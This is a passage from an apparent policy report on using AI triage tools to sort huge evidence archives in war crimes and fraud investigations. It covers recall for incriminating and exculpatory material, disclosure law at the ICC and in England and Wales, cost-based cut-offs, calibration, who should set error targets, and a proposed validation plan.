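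Frequent mention also doesn't show that evidence mattered to the verdict. Prosecutors used witness words at a slightly lower rate in the militia case, where the judges convicted both men, than in the Gbagbo case, where the judges acquitted Gbagbo. The rate in the Al Hassan case was higher than in either. Brown and Wiley trace the Gbagbo acquittal to specific gaps that a word count can't detect, including too little support for the claim that he and an inner circle had formed a common plan.

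The study does show that digital material matters to both sides. In the militia case, defence lawyers mentioned Facebook 459 times and prosecutors 86 times, so a tool that misses social media posts may harm the accused as well as the prosecution. Digital evidence may play a larger part in newer cases, because the crimes in the three cases studied took place between 2010 and 2014, in countries where fewer than 4% of people used the internet.

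To find out how often a conviction depends on a single item, researchers would have to read the judgments instead of counting words in the hearings. For each fact the judges found proved, researchers could count the separate items supporting it and check whether those items came from the same source, language or type of document.

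## What does criminal law require that civil discovery does not?

A war crimes prosecutor searches the same archive for evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence. Evidence of guilt helps the prosecutor's case, so the prosecutor has a strong incentive to find it. If the prosecutor misses some, victims lose the most, and they may never learn that it existed. When searching for evidence of innocence, which harms the case, the prosecutor is in much the same position as a company in a lawsuit that has to search its own files for documents its opponent will use.

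Civil discovery rules are written for cases in which the opponent is present from the start, has lawyers and can complain to a judge. An atrocity investigation may run in secret for years before it has a suspect.

| | US civil discovery | ICC investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Each party, in its own files | The prosecutor, in material from many sources |
| What the searcher must look for | Documents the opponent has requested | Evidence of guilt and of innocence |
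| Who can object | The opponent, before and during the review | The accused, once there is a case; victims, at stages the judges choose |
| What limits the effort | Proportionality, including the money at stake | No stated limit in the duty to investigate |
| Who sets a recall target | The parties or a judge, if anyone | No published target |

### The duties in the Rome Statute

Article 54(1)(a) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, requires the prosecutor to "investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally". *Chapter 3. Specific duties*, part of the court's code of conduct for the prosecutor's office, extends this duty to every step in planning and conducting investigations and prosecutions. Choosing a triage tool and writing its prompt are surely such steps. An office that trained a tool only on proof of guilt would find it hard to show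 that it had complied.

Article 67(2) requires the prosecutor to give the defence any evidence in the office's possession or control that the prosecutor "believes" tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or affect the credibility of prosecution evidence. In case of doubt, the judges decide. Rule 77 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence also lets the defence inspect items material to preparing its case.

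The word "believes" in Article 67(2) leaves a gap when software sorts the evidence, because prosecutors can't hold a belief about a page that nobody in the office has opened. If a duty roster that could clear an officer is in the discard set, the office possesses it but, on a literal reading, has no duty to disclose it, and nobody would know to ask the judges about it. Only the duty to investigate under Article 54 can close this gap, and that article doesn't specify how thorough the search must be.

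Article 67(2) applies only to material in the prosecutor's "possession or control". If a separate body such as the Myanmar mechanism sends the prosecutor 200 items out of millions, the article doesn't clearly cover the items that body kept.

Other articles restrict what the defence can check. Under Article 54(3)(e), the prosecutor may promise a source never to disclose material that the office will use only to generate new evidence. In 2008, judges suspended the ICC's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because such promises conflicted with the duty to disclose. Before trial, the prosecutor may also withhold evidence whose disclosure would gravely endanger a witness, and supply a summary instead. ICC defence lawyers could therefore label validation documents themselves, as the plaintiffs did in the Uber litigation, only for the unrestricted part of an archive.

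Victims have less power to challenge a search. Article 68(3) lets them present their views when a proceeding affects their personal interests, but a missed item may prevent that proceeding from taking place. If the prosecutor finds too little evidence to prosecute, Article 53 requires the office to give its reasons to the judges and to the state or Security Council that referred the situation. Whoever made the referral can ask the judges to review the decision, but Article 53 gives victims no such right. The prosecutor also can't take account of evidence that nobody read when giving those reasons.

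The prosecutor can reconsider a decision on new facts under Article 53(4) of the Rome Statute, and can use additional evidence under Article 61(8) to ask judges to confirm a charge they rejected earlier. But if a roster that clears an accused officer is found ten years late, the officer may have spent those years in prison.

### Why exculpatory recall needs its own figure

Suppose an archive of a million items contains 950 that incriminate an officer and 50 that help him. A tool trained on evidence of guilt sends 100,000 items to reviewers, who recognise everything relevant they see. The tool is good at finding incriminating items but ranks exculpatory ones no better than chance:

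| | In the archive | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Exculpatory | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All relevant items | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

Overall recall of 86% is above the range that the Broiler Chicken order treats as consistent with an adequate review. But the prosecutor sees 171 incriminating items for every exculpatory one, while the ratio in the archive is 19 to one, so the case looks much stronger than it is. The tool could also do worse than chance at finding exculpatory items if rosters, leave slips and hospital records were labelled irrelevant in its training examples.

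Suppose the case against the officer depends on three documents, and one roster would clear him. If misses are independent, the tool finds all three documents 73% of the time and misses the roster 90% of the time. In about 66% of such cases, the prosecutor would have every document needed to charge him but would not have seen the roster.

Better training examples would help, but whether an item is exculpatory depends on the case as much as on the text. The same roster can clear one officer and place another at the scene. A witness's earlier statement with a different date matters only once the prosecutor decides to rely on that witness. A team therefore has to measure exculpatory recall for each suspect, and again when the charges or witnesses change. It may have to do this without knowing the defence, because Article 67 protects the accused's right to remain silent.

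The labelling adds little work. Experts who read a random sample can record separately whether each item might help prove the charge and whether it might help the defence, and some items will get both labels. Finding enough exculpatory items is much harder. They make up 5% of the relevant items here, so finding the 14 needed to support a claim of 80% recall would take about 280,000 random readings, as it would for a crime type of that size in the previous section.

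The team could narrow the population first. Suppose 50,000 items name the officer, his unit or the place of the crime, and 40 of the 50 exculpatory items are among them. Finding 14 of those 40 would take about 17,500 readings, which would take ten reviewers six days instead of 93. But the claim would cover only those 40 items, so recall over all 50 could be as low as 64%. The ten left out might well include evidence that a different unit committed the crime.

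### How England and Wales handle unread material

English police and prosecutors face the same problem in ordinary cases involving phones and computers. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) traces the present system to a 1996 Act that followed repeated disclosure failures and several miscarriages of justice. Police must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point towards or away from a suspect. Prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. Police prepare schedules of the relevant material they don't expect to use as evidence, and prosecutors use these to decide what to inspect.

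Investigators do not have to read everything. In 2006, the Court of Appeal approved searching by sample or keyword in a case where the digital material would have taken at least a lifetime to read. The Attorney General (2011), the government's chief legal adviser, allowed officers to use search terms or "dip sampling" if they recorded and justified what they did. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* now also accepts predictive coding.

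The manual gives strong guidance on documentation. Police should record each search, who ran it and when, the main judgements they made in refining it, and why they left any hits unread. They should also invite the defence to suggest search terms, although the disclosure officer makes the final choice.

It is much weaker on measurement. Any dip sampling must be "statistically robust and capable of repetition", but the manual sets no sample size, confidence level or recall target. *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (Eddison-Cook, 2026) quotes a government figure of more than four million documents for the average fraud case. If police left four million documents unread and found nothing disclosable in a random sample of 1,500, there could still be about 8,000 disclosable documents among the rest. The Crown Prosecution Service also suggests that dip sampling may be more accurate if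 officers concentrate it on particular periods or types of hit, but a targeted sample can't put a limit on what they missed elsewhere.

Under the manual, police also separate out a discard set, the part of a phone download that they consider irrelevant. They don't review it, send it to the prosecutor or list it on the schedules, so the defence has to infer what it contains from a description of the search strategy.

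In July 2026, the government responded to reviews by the barrister Jonathan Fisher and the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson by promising to amend the statutory code of practice. The Home Office said the new code would make clear that nobody has to review every item manually in every case. Police could use technology to identify relevant and potentially disclosable material, and prosecutors could use it to review large volumes of material. A forum that includes defence lawyers and judges would help agree on measures of accuracy, and a separate protocol would cover testing, records and bias.

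The government was more reluctant to accept scrutiny in individual cases. Fisher had proposed that an officer certify in each Crown Court case that any advanced tool was correctly configured and competently operated, but the government preferred to rely on assurance across the whole organisation. General assurance is useful, but a tool that works well on most cases can still fail on the handwriting or slang in a particular case. The government did agree to explore a pilot for the most complex cases, in which prosecutors would have to give the judge full details of how they had configured their software.

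It also supports piloting AI-generated schedules. These schedules need testing for missed items too, because prosecutors use their descriptions to choose what to open. If software summarises the duty roster as "routine staffing record", a prosecutor may leave it unread even though the search found it.

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the largest fraud and bribery cases, has already had to look for documents missed in past searches. It adopted a system called Axcelerate after a pilot in its Rolls-Royce investigation, in which AI checked about 30 million documents for legal privilege, according to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*. In early 2024, the SFO discovered that a configuration error had left some documents out of Axcelerate's search results because of their formatting.

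An older system, Autonomy, raised doubts about convictions. *Disclosure system glitch forces fresh review of SFO conviction cases* (Solicitor News, 2026) reports that the SFO identified 66 past conviction cases that had used Autonomy and needed checking for undisclosed material. By late March 2026, the SFO said it had found no new evidence casting doubt on convictions. But *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software* (Coyle, 2026) also mentions reports that one convicted person could use newly disclosed evidence in an appeal. The SFO's check looks at whether convictions are safe, which matters most to the people convicted. It doesn't measure recall, because a system could miss many disclosable documents without making a conviction unsafe.

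Disclosure failures can also let guilty people go free, so even a prosecutor who cares only about convictions has a reason to measure exculpatory recall. Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* reports that the SFO's London Mining bribery case collapsed ten years after the investigation began, and that 20 other cases went under review. The problem there seems to have involved overlooked evidence bags, not software.

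### What defence lawyers want from the ICC

In a 2023 piece for Opinio Juris, Gabrielle McIntyre and Nicholas Vialle examined the ICC prosecutor's plans to use AI. The office intended to use automated transcription and translation for the "rapid filtration" of incoming information, so staff could focus on the most probative material. McIntyre and Vialle applauded the modernisation but found no published sign that the office had considered its human rights implications. They warned that opaque tools threaten equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case, because the defence can't contest a result if nobody can explain how the software reached it.

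They also suggested that the defence might ask judges to exclude evidence under Article 69(7) if developers had violated people's privacy to build the tool. Excluding evidence would not reduce misses, since judges can exclude only evidence that somebody has found. It is also a weak argument against triage, because a program that ranks a signed order does not change what the order says.

An AI working group of the ICC Bar Association, which represents lawyers practising at the court, made more specific requests in May 2025. Its *Position Paper* calls for "disclosure of algorithms behind evidence selection" and asks that the defence and victims' lawyers have equal access to relevant tools and forensic expertise. The group considers "black box" algorithms incompatible with judicial accountability but welcomes machine learning for organising large collections of evidence.

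The defence couldn't tell from a classifier's complete code which relevant pages were in the discard set. The results of a validation sample would be more informative, and being able to search the discard set would be better still.

Some American states let the defence see almost everything the prosecution holds. The Crown Prosecution Service rejects handing over copies of whole devices for the defence to search. In an atrocity archive, handing over everything could also expose witnesses, and few defence teams could search 28 million items. Leveson recommended a more practical arrangement, in which the defence proposes search terms, subject to the judge's decision, and the prosecution discloses the results. The Home Office has accepted the principle but has not yet decided how it would work with AI tools.

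There are good reasons to use AI review, but they don't justify keeping a tool's miss rate from the defence. The Home Office argues that investigators risk being overwhelmed without technology, and that the reforms should get relevant material to the defence sooner. Human reviewers also miss a great deal, as the tests described earlier showed.

Eddison-Cook, a lawyer at the firm Peters & Peters, asks what a defence team can request, and from whom, if it suspects that the prosecution's AI missed something. The English reforms do not yet settle this. American prosecutors already ask similar questions of companies they investigate. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) reports that prosecutors often demand details of review protocols and question these companies about their AI methods.

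### Which civil standards carry over?

Criminal investigators can use the same sampling statistics as civil litigants. In both settings, a random sample of the discarded items can be used to estimate an upper limit on the number missed. But criminal investigators need separate labels for incriminating and exculpatory items, and usually much larger samples.

Criminal cases also need documentation, and it matters more there than in civil discovery. Ahmadia and colleagues include a written validation plan in their framework for civil cases. An atrocity trial may begin a decade after the triage, when the people who chose the cut-off have left and the supplier has withdrawn the model. Without a record, nobody could explain to the judges why a page went unread.

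Blind labelling is especially valuable for exculpatory items, because the people labelling the sample usually work for the side that the evidence would hurt. English practice offers a partial model, in which a lawyer independent of the prosecuting authority must review seized material that may be legally privileged. A similar lawyer could label a validation sample for exculpatory value without seeing the tool's scores.

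The civil practice of limiting review in proportion to the money at stake doesn't work for criminal cases. In *Da Silva Moore*, the judge could compare the cost of review with the value of the lawsuit, but a torture case has no comparable monetary value. Criminal investigators do limit their work, and English police need only follow reasonable lines of inquiry. But they can't use a sum in dispute to decide how many unread pages are acceptable when a missed one could keep an innocent person in prison.

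Negotiated recall targets also fail in atrocity investigations because the people who bear the risk can't all take part in the negotiation. In civil discovery, a company and its opponent can agree on 75% recall because each accepts the risk for itself. Eddison-Cook contrasts this with the English reforms, in which the government allocates the risk on everyone's behalf. When an atrocity investigator sets a cut-off, the future accused may be unknown, and the victims of an undiscovered massacre can't be represented. Defence counsel can later help choose search terms for exculpatory material, but they can't agree on the victims' behalf to leave incriminating material unread.

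Civil courts tend to wait for someone to show that a review went wrong. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California magistrate judge applied the usual tests of reasonableness and proportionality to a review that used Relativity's aiR. The court would not dictate how a party uses such a tool without a specific showing of deficiency, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). A company's opponent can sometimes show a deficiency with its own copies of emails that the review missed. In a criminal case, an accused officer may remember that a roster existed, but a family that never learned who took their son cannot name a missing document. The prosecutor therefore has to test for those misses without waiting for a complaint.

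## What error rate should be accepted, and who should set it?

Every cut-off puts a price on a miss, even if nobody has chosen one. Investigators who stop where one item in 500 is relevant are in effect deciding that another relevant item isn't worth 500 readings. Decision theory works in the other direction, starting with how bad a miss is and deriving the cut-off from that. A team should read an item if:

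probability that it is relevant × loss from missing it > cost of reading it

If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wasted reading, the team should read every item with more than about one chance in a thousand of being relevant. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the usual formula for this threshold, which it credits to Elkan. The threshold is the harm of a wasted reading divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a miss, which here is one in 1,001. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the same reasoning in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile.

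### Working out the cut-off

Suppose a tool sorts an archive of a million items into four groups but can't rank the items within a group:

| Chance that an item is relevant | Items | Relevant items | Worth reading if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 wasted readings |
| 1% | 40,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 150,000 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.02% | 800,000 | 160 | 5,000 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted readings, the team reads the first three groups, or 200,000 items. Ten reviewers who each read 300 items a day need 67 days. If they recognise every relevant item, they find 1,700 of the 1,860, a recall of 91%. That figure follows from how bad a miss is judged to be and how well the tool ranks items, not from a target chosen in advance. If the tool couldn't rank items at all, each would have a 0.19% chance of being relevant, and the team would have to read the whole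 archive.

The number of wasted readings treated as equal to one missed item doesn't have to be exact, because any number between 500 and 5,000 gives the same cut-off here. But one number can't suit every item. A thousand readings is about three days' work for one reviewer, which seems far too little for the only page linking an officer to a transfer order and too much for the forty-first video of an air strike. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each record can have its own threshold. If missing that page were as bad as 100,000 wasted readings, or about a year and a half of one reviewer's time, any item with more than one chance in 100,000 of being that page would be worth opening.

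Items also take different amounts of time to review. A reviewer who gets through 300 items in an eight-hour day could review 75 ordinary items in the time it takes to play a two-hour recording. If missing a relevant recording of that length would be as bad as spending the time needed to review 1,000 ordinary items, the recording is worth playing only if its chance of being relevant is above 7.5%.

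### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A tool's probabilities are calibrated if about 1% of the items it gives a 1% probability of being relevant are relevant, and likewise for every other value. A tool can rank items well without being calibrated, but a cost-based cut-off depends on the probabilities themselves. If they are ten times too low, a team that means to discard only items with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being relevant will also discard some with a chance of nearly 1 in 100. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when probabilities are badly calibrated.

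One common cause is training on a different proportion of relevant items than the archive contains. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust the threshold for this difference. Suppose half of the training examples were relevant, but only one in a thousand archive items is. If relevant and irrelevant items otherwise look the same as they did in training, an item scored 50% has about a 0.1% chance of being relevant, and one scored 90% has about a 0.9% chance. A team that took the scores at face value and read everything above 0.1% would open items with as little as about a one-in-a-million chance of being relevant.

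Newer models designed to give probabilities still need correcting. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that score how well a passage answers a query, including Jev, whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities. None was calibrated when checked against human judgments. In one test collection, only 66% of the query-passage pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction fitted to 2,257 human-labelled pairs removed much of the error and still worked on queries from a different year and on a new collection.

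That is encouraging, but the pairs came from the top 100 results of a search engine, where relevant passages are fairly common. If one item in a thousand is relevant, 2,257 random items would contain about two relevant ones, which is too few to fit anything. Jev's probabilities also have only two decimal places, so they can't represent a chance of one in a thousand.

A team can check the probabilities near its cut-off by reading a random sample from that part of the queue. If a sample of 10,000 items contained ten relevant ones, the true rate would probably be between 0.05% and 0.18%. That is precise enough for this purpose, since the harm from a miss is much more uncertain.

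### When the staff budget is fixed

The cost-based threshold takes no account of how many people are available to read. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out that it depends only on the costs of the two errors and proposes adjusting the threshold to fit the available resources.

If the ten reviewers have only 17 days, they can read the first two groups and will miss 460 relevant items. The team would have accepted 160 of those misses even with unlimited staff, because finding those items takes more work than they are worth. The other 300 were worth finding, but there was no funding for the reviewers needed to find them. If an institution reports only "75% recall", readers cannot tell how many items were missed for each reason.

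With a fixed budget, the time a reviewer spends on one item reduces what they can find in others. The team should therefore rank items by the probability that they contain important evidence, multiplied by the loss from missing it and divided by reading time. A page with a 0.5% chance of naming a commander may then come before a video with a 20% chance of showing an air strike that is already documented.

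### A fixed recall floor

Some would require every review to reach a high recall, such as 95%. The clearest argument for putting recall first comes from scientific screening. *CARF* (2026), which tested AI screening for systematic reviews, notes that later stages typically can't recover a study that screening wrongly excluded, whereas reading the full text easily removes wrongly included ones. Its proposed model found 160 of 166 eligible studies and wrongly included 119 others. The same imbalance exists in an atrocity archive. A fixed minimum also prevents an institution from quietly lowering its standard when money runs short or when the victims are a group with little political support.

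In *CARF*'s test, readers would have opened fewer than one ineligible study for each eligible one. The invented archive shows how much more a floor can demand when relevant items are rare:

| Recall floor | Items to read | Working days for ten reviewers | Readings per extra relevant item at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50,000 | 17 | 100 |
| 80% | 94,000 | 31 | 500 |
| 90% | 187,000 | 62 | 500 |
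| 95% | 535,000 | 178 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 907,000 | 302 | 5,000 |

These figures exclude the random sample needed to prove that the review met the floor. Raising recall from 90% to 95% takes another 348,000 readings and finds 93 more relevant items. The extra reading may be justified if one of those items is likely to be the signed order, but not if they are mostly duplicates. As Fletcher and Stevenson argue, a recall threshold can force people to keep reading when more evidence wouldn't change the answer.

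*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* reports how accuracy rose with the number of documents read in an experiment with patent searches. A simulated examiner had to decide whether at least one earlier document invalidated a patent application. One policy kept reading only while the chance that the next document would be decisive, multiplied by the value of settling the question, exceeded the cost of reading it. With the strictest standard of evidence tested, this policy read 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision 89% of the time. Always reading 100 documents gave the right decision 96% of the time. A method that aimed to certify a recall target read 2,148 documents and was always right.

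The paper calls that much reading economically irrational, which is true at the prices it assumed. By its figures, replacing the fixed 100 documents with the recall method requires about 49,000 more readings for each wrong decision avoided, which would take ten reviewers about 16 days. That would be unreasonable for a patent office, but a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone with torture might consider it worthwhile.

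The larger objection to a floor is that it takes reviewers' time away from other cases. Suppose many cases each have an archive like the invented one, and each case needs three particular documents. Suppose also that the review finds or misses each document independently of the others. In a year of 220 working days, the ten reviewers could finish 13 archives at 75% recall, three at 90% or one at 95%. They would find all three documents in about five or six cases at 75%, two at 90% and at most one at 95%.

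This is a strong argument against a very high floor for incriminating evidence, but it doesn't work for exculpatory evidence once somebody faces charges. A prosecutor can't tell an innocent officer that the team left his duty roster unread because spending the time elsewhere produced more convictions. A high floor makes more sense when searching for exculpatory evidence, especially as the team can often narrow the search to items about one person, unit or place.

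### A target for each case

Ahmadia and colleagues argue for setting the target case by case. They say a high-stakes patent dispute may justify a different recall target from a routine employment claim, and that in some matters the priority is finding every potentially relevant document, regardless of precision. They want legal teams to set the required recall, precision, confidence level and margin of error before the review starts.

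Setting the target case by case fits the decision rule, because the loss from a miss differs between cases. A case that rests on thousands of routine messages showing a working chain of command can tolerate many misses, unlike one that rests on a signature. A case-by-case target also lets a team spend more when a suspect is in custody or when the first results suggest that a whole type of document is missing.

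But flexible targets also make it easier to stop early. An institution under pressure to close a file can find reasons why 60% was enough. Precedent does little to prevent this, since Ahmadia and colleagues themselves say that the federal courts have not provided a standard for measuring successful discovery. An institution that sets targets case by case should therefore record the target and its reasons before anyone sees the results, and explain any later reduction.

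This approach is harder to apply to shared archives. A single cut-off for the IIIM's repository would have to suit hundreds of investigations, so the IIIM would need to rank its holdings again for each request instead of discarding items once.

### Ranking without discarding

A third view is that AI may order the queue but should never remove anything from it. HRDAG worked this way with the messages from perpetrators' phones. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* describes the same approach in Rayyan, a screening tool for scientific reviews that ranks abstracts without classifying them. The ranking improved consistency, but people still had to screen most of the records.

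If AI scores only set the order of review, a low score does no permanent harm. The team doesn't need calibrated probabilities or a defensible cut-off, and if investigators later learn that "parcels" means prisoners, the messages containing that word are still in the queue. This is the best policy for any collection that people can finish reviewing. At 300 items a day each, ten reviewers would need about a year to get through the 700,000 Syrian government documents that SJAC helped preserve.

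Reviewers can't finish 28 million items, so the last one they reach becomes the cut-off. For very large archives, a weaker rule than reading everything is still useful. Every unread item should stay searchable, keep the status "unread", and get a new score when the case changes. Even this costs money, and during the year to January 2026 the IIIM had to limit the scope of searches in its repository.

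### Better than the achievable alternative

The most permissive view is that AI triage is acceptable whenever it finds more than people could find without it. Ahmadia and colleagues come close to this view when they write that no review is perfect and "Perfection is Not the Standard". Judge Peck also came close to it in *Da Silva Moore*, when he preferred software to the available alternatives. The argument is especially strong in atrocity work. Rejecting a tool because it misses 30% of the relevant items usually leaves most of the archive unread, and people who do read everything also miss a great deal.

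Comparing AI with human review makes the real baseline look better than it is, because investigative bodies are short of staff. By January 2026, the IIIM had received requests relating to 362 investigations and prosecutions and had assisted with 259 of them. It had declined requests for analysis and witness interviews, and its average response time had increased. Its proposed budget for 2026 was 14.5% lower than the year before, with 12 fewer posts. The IIMM (2026) expected to have to cut 20% of its staff posts. IWPR's *Artificial Intelligence and War Crimes Investigations* reports that investigators in Ukraine, where there were already more than 107,000 proceedings and millions of documents and other possible evidence, said AI could save a great deal of staff time.

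Ten reviewers working for a year could read 660,000 items, or 2.4% of the Myanmar mechanism's archive. If they read in order of arrival, they would expect to find about 2.4% of the relevant items. A tool that put 60% of the relevant items in the first 660,000 would let them find 25 times as many. It would be hard to justify rejecting that tool for falling short of an 80% minimum.

This test is too easy, because almost any tool passes it. A tool that found 5% would double the result, yet an investigator with a list of names and a keyword search might do much better. A fair test would compare the tool with the best use of the same money, including targeted searches, a better tool, or more interviews. It also has to cover each important kind of evidence, because a tool can find more items overall while missing the rosters that a search for an officer's name would have found.

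If a tool works better than the alternative, that justifies using it to decide what people read first, but not telling a family, a judge or a defence lawyer that the archive contains nothing more. A screened archive looks finished in a way that an unread backlog doesn't, so a funder may see no reason to pay for more readers. An institution should therefore have evidence of the tool's recall (the share of relevant items it finds) before closing a case based on a screened archive, even if it started using the tool without that evidence.

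### What extra reading costs

Reading more items delays cases. In the invented archive, raising the floor from 90% to 95% adds 116 working days of review, or more than five months. Meanwhile victims wait, witnesses may die, and an accused person may spend the time in custody. Suspects who are free can use the delay to disappear. Since the fall of the Assad government, national authorities have asked the IIIM for help in tracking suspects believed to have fled Syria.

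Investigators can also waste money unintentionally by reading more items than they need to. Lewis and colleagues found that overshooting a recall target is a major source of excess cost, though earlier research had treated it as harmless or even desirable. The extra reading also takes investigators' time away from other cases.

Reviewing the evidence can also harm the reviewers. The IIIM is developing guidance to prevent vicarious trauma, the psychological harm that can come from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. The IIMM's image platform flags graphic and disturbing pictures for the same reason. The decision rule should count this harm as part of the burden of reading an item. But assigning violent images a higher burden would also raise their cut-off, and the team would then discard some of the most direct evidence of the crimes. Blurred previews, shorter shifts and rotation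 reduce the harm without raising the cut-off. If staff routinely skipped the flagged pictures, however, the flags would become a second, untested filter.

Reading also takes staff time away from interviews and field work. In the last group of the invented archive, finding one more relevant item takes 5,000 readings, or about 17 days of one reviewer's time. Interviewing an insider who can explain how the unit filed its orders might take less time and show the team where to search. The IIIM has made this kind of choice openly. It paused its case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017 because it needed archives and witnesses inside Syria, and moved staff to work such as collecting new material and establishing where existing evidence came from.

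### Who should set the target?

Prosecutors are the obvious people to set the error rate, because they know what a case lacks and are responsible for bringing it. They can reasonably judge how serious it is to miss incriminating evidence, but they shouldn't decide alone how hard to look for evidence that would weaken their own case. In many atrocity archives, no prosecutor is involved when the screening takes place, so staff at a body such as the IIMM set an error rate that later prosecutors have to accept.

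Judges are better placed to protect the accused. New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases* describes Jonathan Fisher's proposal for the most demanding English cases, in which the prosecution would tell the court about its search technology and the defence would then identify the issues for trial. About four weeks later, the judge would hold a hearing on how to manage disclosure. At such a hearing, a judge could hear both sides and set a recall target for exculpatory evidence. But the hearing requires a defendant, so none would take place for a crime that everyone overlooked because of the triage.

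Victims bear most of the loss when incriminating evidence goes unread. Bernard Duhaime, the UN special rapporteur on truth and justice, said at a meeting that Impunity Watch helped organise that victims must be "at the centre" of efforts to understand what AI means for transitional justice. Their representatives can say which losses matter most, such as whether finding a missing person's burial place should count as much as identifying a commander. The IIIM could ask them about this at the regular meetings it already holds with survivors' associations. But victims don't all want the same thing, and spending more hours reading evidence for one group may leave fewer for another's case. Victims also can't decide how much exculpatory evidence an accused person may lose.

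Funders have no formal role in choosing a cut-off, but they often determine it. According to the IIMM, the sole funder of its projects on Burmese-language evidence analysis and on witness protection ended its contributions. Setting a different recall target cannot make up for losing the people who read the language. The Express Tribune's *Funding cuts threaten UN Rohingya evidence probe* reports that only 73% of the mechanism's annual budget of $15 million was available. The mechanism's head, Nicholas Koumjian, feared that if the work were scaled back, perpetrators would conclude that they need not worry about being charged. Funders can also demand technology in place of staff. The Just Security article argues that funders should stop requiring cloud systems in the name of innovation and should expect less of AI on large video collections.

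These groups should share responsibility for setting the target. Before screening begins, the institution that holds the archive could consult victims' groups and defence lawyers, then publish a minimum weight for a missed item. The forum planned for England and Wales, which Eddison-Cook welcomes for including the defence and the judiciary from the outset, is a possible model. Prosecutors could then require a higher weight for a particular case, but not a lower one, and judges could set the standard for exculpatory evidence once someone is charged.

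Funders would still control the total budget, but the institution could show them what each amount buys. In the invented archive, the institution could tell a government that its grant pays for 17 days of reading, which gives about 75% recall, and that reviewers would find 274 more relevant items in another 45 days. The government could still refuse to fund the extra days, but it would know roughly how much evidence would go unread.

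## What checks and oversight would a sound screening programme need?

A recall target changes little unless somebody tests whether the review met it and can act if it didn't. Civil litigators have worked out most of the steps for such a test, and Grossman and Cormack offer a model protocol adapted from the Broiler Chicken order. The plan below applies those steps to an archive of a million items and adds the steps a criminal investigation needs. The added steps are proposals, and no investigating body appears to have published such a plan.

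### A validation plan for a million items

| Step | Established in civil practice | Proposed for atrocity archives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define relevance | Written criteria for reviewers and checkers | Separate definitions for incriminating and exculpatory items, tested on a trial batch |
| 2. Fix the targets | Measures, confidence level and triggers for more review, all in writing | One target for the tool and another for the reviewers |
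| 3. Draw a reference sample | Random samples of accepted, rejected and excluded documents | One random sample of the whole archive, large enough for rare items |
| 4. Read it blind | An expert who can't see scores or earlier labels | A second team as a control |
| 5. Report by group | Sampling by source or document type in high-stakes cases | Separate results for exculpatory items and each main language |
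| 6. Respond to a failure | More review, then another test | No discarding until the review passes |
| 7. Keep a record | Methods, raw counts, margins of error and corrections | Every item's score, with totals open to the public |

A programme would first need to define what counts as relevant, because every later number depends on that definition. In the Irish tests, a vague definition let people reject almost every document in a discard sample. To catch this early, two experts could label the same 200 items, including some already known to be relevant, and rewrite any part of the definition they apply differently. For the Syrian officer in the earlier example, the definition of exculpatory evidence would have to cover rosters, leave slips and hospital records that show where he was.

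Hardly any review could meet a 95% recall target for the whole process in an honest test. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams label the same documents, each marks as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents the other does. Neither team is necessarily careless, since relevance is partly a matter of judgement. So even if a tool sends every relevant item to reviewers, measured recall may be only about 70% when an independent expert checks their labels. Insisting on 95% would tempt checkers to look at the reviewers' labels before assigning their own.

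The plan therefore needs separate targets for the tool and the reviewers. The tool's target might be 95% confidence that it sent at least 80% of the relevant items to a person. The tool can reach this target even when people disagree about relevance, because it can send borderline items too. For the reviewers, Grossman and Cormack suggest a comparison that they said in 2020 nobody had yet used. Two equally qualified teams label the sample separately. One team's labels serve as the reference, and the reviewers pass if they match it at least as well as the other team does. This is fairer than a fixed percentage, but it can't reveal an error that everyone makes, such as misreading a code word.

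Ahmadia and colleagues advise parties who commit to a numerical target to agree on a way to change it for good cause. They add that the parties may accept a lower result if further work isn't worth the cost. This is reasonable when an opposing party has to agree, but an atrocity investigation often has no opposing party yet, so someone outside the review team should have to approve any lower figure.

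Grossman and Cormack's protocol samples 400 documents that reviewers accepted, 400 they rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. If a keyword search removed documents beforehand, it also samples 1,600 of those. These samples are too small here. Suppose 2,000 of an archive's one million items are relevant, and the tool excludes 950,000 items. Even if a sample of 1,600 exclusions contained no relevant items, it could not rule out about 2,200 relevant items among all the exclusions, which is more than the whole archive contains.

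The team could instead draw items at random from the whole archive, including bad scans, before any filtering, until the experts have found 50 relevant ones. That would take about 25,000 readings, or a little over eight days for the ten reviewers imagined earlier. Under the earlier binomial rule, the tool meets its target if it sent at least 45 of the 50 to reviewers. A tool with a true recall of 95% would meet this threshold 96% of the time, and one with 90% would meet it 62% of the time. Nobody who trains the tool or writes its prompt should see the sample.

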